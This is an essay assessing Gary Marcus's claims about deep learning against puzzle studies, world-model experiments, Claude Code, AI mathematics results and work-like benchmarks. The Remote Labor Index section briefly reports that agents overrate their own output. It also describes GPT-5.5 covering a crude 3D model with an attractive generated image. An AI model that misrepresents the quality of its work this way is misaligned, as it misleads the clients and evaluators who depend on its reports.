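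Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles, and sometimes worse. They did better on medium-difficulty ones, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Marcus called the paper a devastating blow to the hope that LLMs would lead directly to AGI.

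Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as a co-author. Apple had asked for every move, and two of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens a move, a fifteen-disc solution would take about 330,000. Apple also marked the models wrong for not solving river crossings with six or more pairs of travellers and a three-person boat, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, several models wrote a correct one.

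Lawsen's criticism of the river crossings is decisive, but his point about output limits explains only part of the tower results. Eight discs need about 2,500 tokens at the same rate, and Marcus pointed out that models were already failing at that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) removed the output limit by asking for a few moves at a time, and models still stumbled at around eight discs. It also reported that models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when solutions existed.

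Some collapse is likely even for a system that knows the rule. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 77% for eight discs (0.999^255), 36% for ten, and practically zero for fifteen. Most people would also slip somewhere in the 1,023 moves that ten discs require. Such errors can't explain why the models wrote less as puzzles got harder, but they mean a sudden fall in the score doesn't necessarily show a limit to understanding.

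*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) showed how much such slips matter. The software had a small model work out one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. It solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. People had supplied the strategy and the voting scheme, so the result shows that software can make an unreliable model reliable when each step is simple. The models Apple tested are also far behind today's, which can master the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

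### Models of the world

Marcus's deepest complaint is that LLMs don't keep track of what is true in the situation they are describing. Researchers have tested whether training on sequences can produce an internal model of that situation, with mixed results.

The best positive result comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without showing it a board. They then trained a second network to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they altered the board state encoded in that activity, the transformer's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. The transformer had evidently built and was using a model of the board. But Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and the training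 data contained about 20 million games.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, when they trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the map that the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained streets that don't exist and couldn't. Closing 1% of the streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas a driver who knew the city would go round the closures. Models trained on random routes instead of efficient ones had more accurate maps, perhaps because they had seen more unusual turns. This is further evidence that variety in the training data matters.

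In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why the law matters with Edmond Halley, who in 1705 used Newton's law to predict a comet's return about 75 years later, from little data about that comet. Someone who had only fitted a curve to each known planet could not have predicted the return.

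These are strong results about small transformers trained on one kind of data. They show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate model of the world, as Marcus says, but the Othello result shows that it can produce one. We can't tell from either how good the models inside a leading LLM are. Current systems can handle the frog story and follow much more complicated ones. The game programs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote with the Schema harness are close to the kind of explicit model Marcus asks for, though people designed the procedure.

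### Was deep learning hitting a wall?

Marcus made his most famous claim in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in *Nautilus* in March 2022, when OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-3. Researchers had found that language models improved predictably with more data and computing power. Marcus replied that these "scaling laws" were only observations, and that they measured how well a model predicted words, not how well it understood them. He wrote that the field might already be running into limits, and that larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

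He had some good evidence. At the end of 2021, a program built entirely from hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of about three to one in a contest at NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon every time. GPT-3 also made strange mistakes. Given a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank the mixture and died.

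About a year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far better at the kinds of question in the essay. By the measure of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 in mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. If the wall meant that deep learning would soon stop improving at reasoning, Marcus was wrong. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. The essay did argue that, and nobody has refuted it. But it also suggested that diminishing returns might already have begun, and its title lacked the text's caution.

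Marcus's lists of specific failures had the same problem. Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, pointed out that most of the flaws Marcus had listed had quickly disappeared in later versions of GPT. Marcus agreed that correct answers had become more likely but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. An underlying problem could remain after many such fixes, but each fix is some evidence against it, and Marcus seldom says how many would change his mind.

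Marcus made a narrower claim in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, later than many people expected, and it was a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been. Marcus wrote that nobody with intellectual integrity should still believe that "pure scaling" would lead to AGI. He used the term to mean making models and their training data larger without changing the design.

Progress didn't slow afterwards, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 and METR's findings at Anthropic show. Anyone who took Marcus to mean that LLMs would soon stop improving would have been badly misled.

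But this progress doesn't show what scaling alone can do, because since 2024 developers have also added large amounts of reinforcement learning, more computation while a model is answering, and tools such as programming environments. Companies would have had less reason to add these if bigger pretraining runs had been enough. This supports Marcus, but less than he sometimes suggests, because reinforcement learning still adjusts the weights of a neural network and is part of deep learning. The tools, however, run ordinary code with explicit variables and rules, and Marcus now cites Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code as evidence that he was right about hybrids.

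## Whether tool-using systems support or undercut Marcus

Whether Claude Code counts in Marcus's favour depends on what kind of hybrid his argument requires. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he describes how AI split almost from the start between training neural networks on examples and writing explicit rules, programs and logic in which people decide what each symbol means. A neurosymbolic system combines the two. Even a chatbot with a calculator attached would meet that definition, so whether a system supports his argument depends largely on where the symbols are and what they contribute.

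| Where the symbols are | Example | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| In the network's design | A network with a built-in copying operation | Treat every instance of a variable alike |
| In a checker that guides a search | AlphaProof | Reject invalid steps |
| In tools the model chooses to call | A chatbot that writes and runs Python | Compute exact answers on request |
| In the harness | Claude Code | Carry out commands, manage memory, enforce permissions |

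Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. A neural network proposes steps, Lean rejects any that break the rules of logic, and training rewards complete proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. A more recent system has a language model propose strategies while Lean checks each step. According to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), this system solved nine open problems posed by Erdős.

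In 2001 Marcus argued that abstract thinking needs operations over variables, which a neural network could in principle contain. A network that developed them in training would satisfy that thesis without outside tools. In 2020 he also called for explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world alongside the network. AlphaProof meets part of that demand, because its reasoning has to follow explicit rules. So does a Python program when the answer depends on what the program computes. A harness is the weakest case, because most of its rules are about how to run the model, not about the problem the user wants to solve.

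### The argument from Claude Code

After Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus made his case in April 2026 in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He pointed to print.ts, a part of the program he described as a 3,167-line kernel with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. A branch point is where a program does different things depending on a condition, such as refusing a command if the user has forbidden it. In Marcus's view, Anthropic wrote these rules by hand because an LLM is too erratic to trust when a pattern has to be right. In a post on X, he also counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

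He then made a stronger claim about cause. Claude Code was not better because of scaling, he wrote: "It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

One reply is that nearly all software contains code of this kind. An airline's booking site has many conditional branches, and nobody regards it as a step towards AGI. Marcus's figures show that Claude Code is complicated, but not that the complexity makes it good at programming. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part of the code a mess.

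Critics also point out that the model decides when to use the tools. When someone reports a bug, the model chooses which files to read, what to change and which tests to run, and the harness carries out those choices. In a classical expert system, by contrast, programmers wrote the rules for solving the problem. The critics are right that the model does most of the problem-solving, but they undervalue the tools. Running a test shows whether the new code passes it, which a model can't establish just by predicting the result.

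The third reply is that Marcus's thesis has grown weaker. Critics say he used to argue that LLMs were the wrong approach and now counts any LLM that can run code as evidence for his view. That is partly unfair, because in 2018 he already wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several. But the critics are right that a thesis this broad is nearly impossible to refute. The photo taggers of 2018 also ran inside ordinary programs with conditional branches, and Marcus did not call them neurosymbolic. If ordinary surrounding code is enough, every AI product confirms his view, including the ones he criticised.

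### Changing the model and changing the harness

The claim that the harness explains most of Claude Code's success is testable. If it is true, using a better model in a very simple harness should improve results only a little, and improving the harness should help a great deal even with the same model.

The simplest well-known harness for programming is mini-SWE-agent, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford released in 2025. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and the only tool it gives the model is a command line. The researchers have used it to compare models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Some of them had earlier built SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness with special commands for viewing and editing files, and compared it with a plain command line on a different set of 300 problems. The games of ARC-AGI-3 can also be used to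 compare both models and harnesses.

| Kept the same | Changed | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Software problems | About 22% → 74% |
| ARC Prize's standard harness | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2 | Hidden games | 0.5% → 81.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Plain command line to SWE-agent | Software problems | 11% → 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original harness to one that keeps its reasoning | Public games | 13.3% → 38.3% |
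| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original harness to Schema | Public games | 13.3% → 95.4% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim, because the models improved greatly while their harnesses hardly changed, and one of those harnesses has almost no rules of its own. Some of the gain on software problems may come from training on fixes published on the web, but that would still be a change in the model.

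The last row is the best evidence for Marcus, because Schema has the model write game programs that are close to the explicit world models he asks for. Some of the gain came from repeating bad runs, but such programs can evidently help a lot when a model would otherwise lose track of what it has worked out.

These comparisons don't show that scaling made Claude Code good. Newer models have also had more reinforcement learning and better data, which Marcus's choice between scaling and symbols leaves out. The comparisons also don't remove tools altogether. A model using mini-SWE-agent can still search files and run tests, so its success is evidence against the importance of an elaborate harness, but not against the importance of running code. A direct test of the harness would run the same Claude model in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on the same tasks.

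### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematics is the hardest case for Marcus. Proof requires the abstract, rule-governed reasoning that he says deep learning handles badly, and AI has become very good at it since 2025. Mathematics also has the best symbolic tools of any subject, such as the proof assistant Lean. Lean can help a model find a proof if the model trains with it or consults it while working, but if Lean only checks the finished proof, it just makes people more confident in the result.

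| Result | How the model worked | Lean's known role |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 2025 | Ordinary language, without tools | None |
| Unit distance disproof, May 2026 | Long chain of thought in ordinary language | None reported |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | A large team of agents | Checked the proof afterwards |
| OpenAI's manuscripts, October 2026 | Mostly one agent and one prompt | Checked many of the proofs; any other role undisclosed |
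| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude, guided by an expert | The whole published proof is in Lean |

At the 2025 Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model worked for two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, as the students did, without internet access or mathematical software. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, according to Scientific American. Three former medallists graded its proofs, and 26 of the 630 students did better. Google DeepMind reached the same score with a model that also worked in ordinary language. The company had scored 28 a year earlier using Lean, a formal proof language.

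A model that takes an exam without tools may still have been trained with a proof checker. OpenAI's three-person team says it didn't train its model that way. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of the use of formal verification tools. If this is accurate, the Olympiad result is hard to reconcile with the view that a network needs an outside symbolic engine to produce rigorous arguments. Soon afterwards, one member of the Lean community (2025) predicted that connecting such a model to Lean would let AI start doing mathematical research on its own.

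Unlike Olympiad problems, which have known solutions, the unit distance problem had been open for 80 years. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that, for any positive ε, this number stays below *n*^(1+ε) when *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit for one fixed ε. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then made the argument explicit and obtained ε = 0.014114.

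The computer scientist Cal Newport, whose comments Marcus published in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, thought the real technical news was that chain-of-thought reasoning had produced the unit distance result without the intricate scaffolding of earlier systems. In one such system, AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs and other software scores them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve was tried on 67 problems, slightly improving the best known result on 23 and matching it on 36. The unit distance result was a bigger advance and relied less on symbolic guidance, which suggests that better models mattered more than better scaffolding.

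Marcus argued that the disproof was AI-assisted, while OpenAI and the mathematicians who checked it treated it as AI-generated. People did choose the problem, pick the argument out of a long transcript and rewrite it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, gives a shorter version that the nine verified themselves, and traces its crucial ideas to earlier human work. But mathematicians routinely build on one another's ideas, and rewriting a proof is a smaller contribution than finding it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that Daniel Litt, one of the nine, called the disproof the first result "produced autonomously by an AI" that he found exciting in itself.

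Marcus's better objection was that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had tried. One success in 1,000 problems means much less than one in ten.

### From Navier–Stokes to 372 problems

OpenAI's next famous result, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), showed that in the equations of fluid motion, a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. In a post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents reached their solution in about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to write and check it in Lean.

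The agents may have benefited from other people's work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on related problems with AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on their sessions. He says OpenAI told him that it did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training.

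The October manuscripts gave the number of attempts, which Marcus had complained was missing. The model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced solutions or partial results on 372, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), whereas the Navier–Stokes effort had used 10,000 agents.

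Marcus replied the next day in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*. He wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew the model's design, how it was trained, or whether it wrote whole proofs before checking them or went back and forth with Lean. He said it might be a real step towards AGI, or "a clever leveraging of Lean" in a subject where computers can check answers. He was wrong to say that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, because OpenAI's release included the number of problems attempted.

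Marcus was right to ask about Lean, but the release offers only indirect evidence. By 10 October, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more as it obtained them. If the model had found every proof by writing Lean, OpenAI would presumably have had all the Lean versions from the start, so the model probably wrote many of its proofs in ordinary language first. It could still have trained on problems checked with Lean, as Marcus suspected, and OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

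### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied much more heavily on Lean. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out.

AI had made progress on the problem in stages. In the summer, someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try it. Claude failed, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2% (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude.

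The published proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's own checker and four independently written checkers accepted it. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

The proof needed a checker. If an author had a 99.999% chance of getting each lemma right, the chance that all 819,000 were right would be about 0.03% (0.99999^819,000). Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, so nobody could have vouched for it by reading it. This is the best example in mathematics of the combination Marcus recommends, in which a network proposes ideas and explicit rules ensure that each step is valid.

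In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons not to treat it as a sign of AGI. Alpöge had guided Claude extensively, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have succeeded alone. The work also depended on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines that people had built over several years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. As far as Marcus had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques.

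Marcus's point about guidance is sound for this proof, but it doesn't apply to the October manuscripts, most of which needed only one prompt. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Quanta drew the same contrast. His claim about techniques looks doubtful. The proof adapts a method that worked for a related problem about curves, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for carrying it over to the whole numbers. Marcus also cited a length of 250,000 pages as evidence of inelegance. Alpöge later said that figure was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the true length at 60,000. That is still far too long to read comfortably.

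### Patient search and general ability

Some of AI's success in mathematics comes from persistence. Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's full output on the unit distance problem, said that it had kept pursuing approaches that people might dismiss as not worth their time. Most mathematicians had believed Erdős's conjecture and tried to prove it, while the model tried to disprove it. This suggests that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which would make its success less impressive. One counterexample can refute a statement about infinitely many cases, whereas a general proof has to cover them all.

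The record doesn't support that explanation. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by the user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in the October manuscripts, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

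A general proof can still combine existing techniques, and mathematicians will need time to work out how many of the ideas are new. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could use those ideas to do new things, some of practical value.

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else. The comparison fits Lean, which cannot help with a medical diagnosis, but it fits the models poorly, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about medicine. "Brute force" may suit a proof of 17 million lines that took months of guided work, but it poorly describes the October results, which took about three hours of chatbot computing on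 average.

Marcus's broader warning, that success on checkable problems may not carry over to other work, is much stronger. He says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other subjects, and so far they have. The transfer experiments give little reason to expect a model trained on proofs to become equally good at law. OpenAI's account of the Olympiad model weakens the warning somewhat, because a training method that works without a formal checker might also work in subjects that don't have one. But experts usually agree on whether a written proof is correct, so it is easier to judge than a business plan.

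### Which of Marcus's claims survive

Marcus was right that the most useful systems would combine neural networks with symbolic tools. In a later post on X, he denied that he saw the laboratories' use of such tools as a failure, and he can fairly count it as a success for an approach he promoted when it was unpopular. But his explanation of Claude Code doesn't hold up, because models have improved so much in harnesses with hardly any rules.

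The claim that a network can't reason rigorously about abstract matters without outside symbols has held up worst. The Olympiad model reasoned this way without them, and the unit distance model apparently did too. Marcus's older thesis, that abstract reasoning needs operations over variables somewhere in the system, could still be true of both models. Researchers found signs of such operations inside Llama. Finding them in these two models would support Marcus, even if they had developed through ordinary training, but outsiders can't check while OpenAI keeps the models private.

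Marcus doesn't think symbolic tools are enough for AGI. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises a 2026 interview in which he said that AI also needs better ways to build models of the world, reason about time and space, and derive structured representations from raw data. He expects these problems to take at least a decade to solve. The mathematical results are weak evidence either way, because a mathematician states the problem exactly before the model starts, and the problem doesn't change while the model works.

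## Tests of whether AI can do a person's job

Part of most jobs is finding out what the problem is, and the problem may change before anyone solves it. A new bookkeeper, for example, learns that one client always sends receipts late and that the account called "misc" is mostly postage. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare models, leave out nearly all of this.

Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that testers choose the questions for almost every benchmark in advance, so AI teams end up tuning their models to those questions at least indirectly. This can happen without cheating. A team that tries ten training recipes and keeps the one with the best benchmark score is selecting partly for whatever helps with those particular questions.

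### How small errors add up

A job usually takes many steps, and small errors add up as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If errors are independent and never corrected, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake 36% of the time (0.98^50). A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so 95% of the time. The two models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps.

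The sum changes if the model notices its mistakes. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, and catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do any harm. The chance that a step ends up right is then:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

A model that is 98% reliable per step and catches and fixes half its errors completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time. If it fixes 95% of its errors, it succeeds 95% of the time, as often as a model that is 99.9% reliable per step without checking. But if it also changes one in every 100 correct steps into a wrong one, its success rate falls to 58%.

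A good deal of recent progress seems to come from AI models getting better at correcting their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced METR's time horizons, attributed the gains mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote 136 sets of four similar questions and put each question to a model six times. From the results, they calculated how often the model would get all 16 answers right if asked each question in a set four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed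 the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

If errors had been independent, the five best models would have averaged about 60% (0.969^16). They did better because each model's mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The rest came from questions it sometimes got right, which are the only ones where asking again can help.

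These results don't show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made some model fail, and they didn't measure how consistently people answer. Four people tried the first question in each set, and the team dropped any set where fewer than three of them got it right. Even on the remaining sets, people working without a calculator were right only 91% of the time.

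People and models make different kinds of mistakes. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics and logic, whereas models did the reverse, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. A manager has a fair idea of what a tired clerk will get wrong and can check for it, but it is harder to know what to check when a system can prove a theorem but miscounts the keys on a ring.

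### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test to address the problem of fixed questions. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Ng thinks this rewards the wrong thing, because when the Loebner Prize competition used the test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

In Ng's version, a judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. An AI or a skilled professional does all the work through a computer with internet access, a browser and programs such as Zoom, like a remote worker without a webcam. The work can begin with training. In Ng's example, the subject learns to be a call-centre operator, then takes calls, and receives feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional.

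The test would measure learning on the job, which ordinary benchmarks mostly leave out. An AI that forgot the feedback it got on Monday would repeat the same mistakes on Tuesday. It could keep notes, as an employee can, and the judge would see whether the notes were good enough.

The result depends heavily on which job the judge picks. Call-centre work is a poor choice because many companies want to automate it, which gives developers a strong incentive to train for it. A judge who wanted the AI to fail could choose work full of small visual details. Picking jobs at random from a long list of computer-based occupations would be fairer. But the list would exclude driving a truck through unfamiliar rainforest, which is Ng's example of what AI can't learn, so an AI could pass repeatedly and still be unable to do that.

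On DeepLearning.AI's forum, a reader of the proposal in *The Batch* doubted that a person could design a job novel enough to avoid known patterns. This standard seems too strict, since a new employee also relies on known patterns. The important condition is that the AI has had no more preparation for the job than the person.

The choice of person is a bigger difficulty. Ng asks for a skilled professional but doesn't specify how much experience they should have in the job. Someone with ten years in call centres sets a much higher standard than a capable person on their first day, and only a comparison with the newcomer shows whether the AI learns as well as people do. Skilled people also differ, so an AI that matched one operator might do worse than another. Ng also doesn't specify whether the judge should know which subject is the AI, which would be hard to hide if it answered every email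 within seconds.

Passing once would be weak evidence of generality, because an AI that could do half of all computer-based jobs would have a 50% chance of passing on one drawn at random. Ten passes in ten random jobs would justify 95% confidence only that the AI could do at least 74% of all such jobs (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Testing ten jobs would also take 30 person-weeks if, for each job, the judge needed a week to design it and a week to supervise, and the human subject worked for a week. The judge could hardly reuse the jobs, because developers could prepare for any that had become public.

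Some researchers object to comparing AI with the person it might replace. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, summarises an article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues. They would instead ask whether an AI suits a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable or more dependent, and whether its use benefits society. The answers would be useful to an employer or a government, but they wouldn't show how close AI is to human-level intelligence.

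### Freelance projects and office work

Ng suggested running his test as a competition. Several existing measurements share parts of its design, and the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has the most realistic work. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average and cost about $600 each. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

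At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates from summer 2026 of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave a slightly higher figure for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), American export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and Fable 5 had succeeded on 16.1% of those. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes in all 240 projects, so the evaluators probably finished the rest.

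Some of the improvement came from giving the agents better resources. They now get up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticises the work as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own output. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. But companies have since released stronger models, so 15.8% probably understates what AI could do by December.

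AI can't yet replace the human evaluators, which makes Ng's test harder to run cheaply. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of older models. When it graded newer ones, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured block, which someone had to open the 3D file to notice.

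OpenAI's GDPval covers more ordinary office work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A typical task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and the average one takes a professional seven hours. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. Brand and Burnham report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that by February, GPT-5.2 Pro's work was better 60% of the time and equally good another 14%.

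### How long a task AI can finish

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel tried to predict METR's time horizons. To measure these, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. The panel forecast the 80% horizon, which is a higher standard. A horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work by itself.

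For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the best models could do nearly all the test tasks. METR (2026) had just enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable.

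A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, which is one reason an employer can't count on it for a day and a half of work. If the risk of failure grew steadily with the length of the task, the same model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes (12 hours × ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5). In practice, failures cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

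The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's human testers start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that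 difficulty for AI hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

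### Why the results look so different

| Measurement | Work | Typical time for a person | Recent top result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual | 29 hours | 15.8% (Fable 5, summer 2026) | At least as good as a professional's work |
| GDPval | Office tasks, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | Better than a professional's work or equal to it |
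| METR time horizon | Software tasks | Minutes to more than a day | About 12 hours (Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Tasks of this length succeed half the time |
| Humanity's First Exam | Easy questions, many with pictures | About a minute | 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | Right on four similar questions, four times each |

The dates explain only part of the difference. In February, Opus 4.6 had the top score on the Remote Labor Index, 4%. Brand and Burnham think it might also have scored above 74% on GDPval, because it outscored GPT-5.2 on another company's version of that test. So models of the same generation could match professionals on most GDPval tasks but on almost none of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

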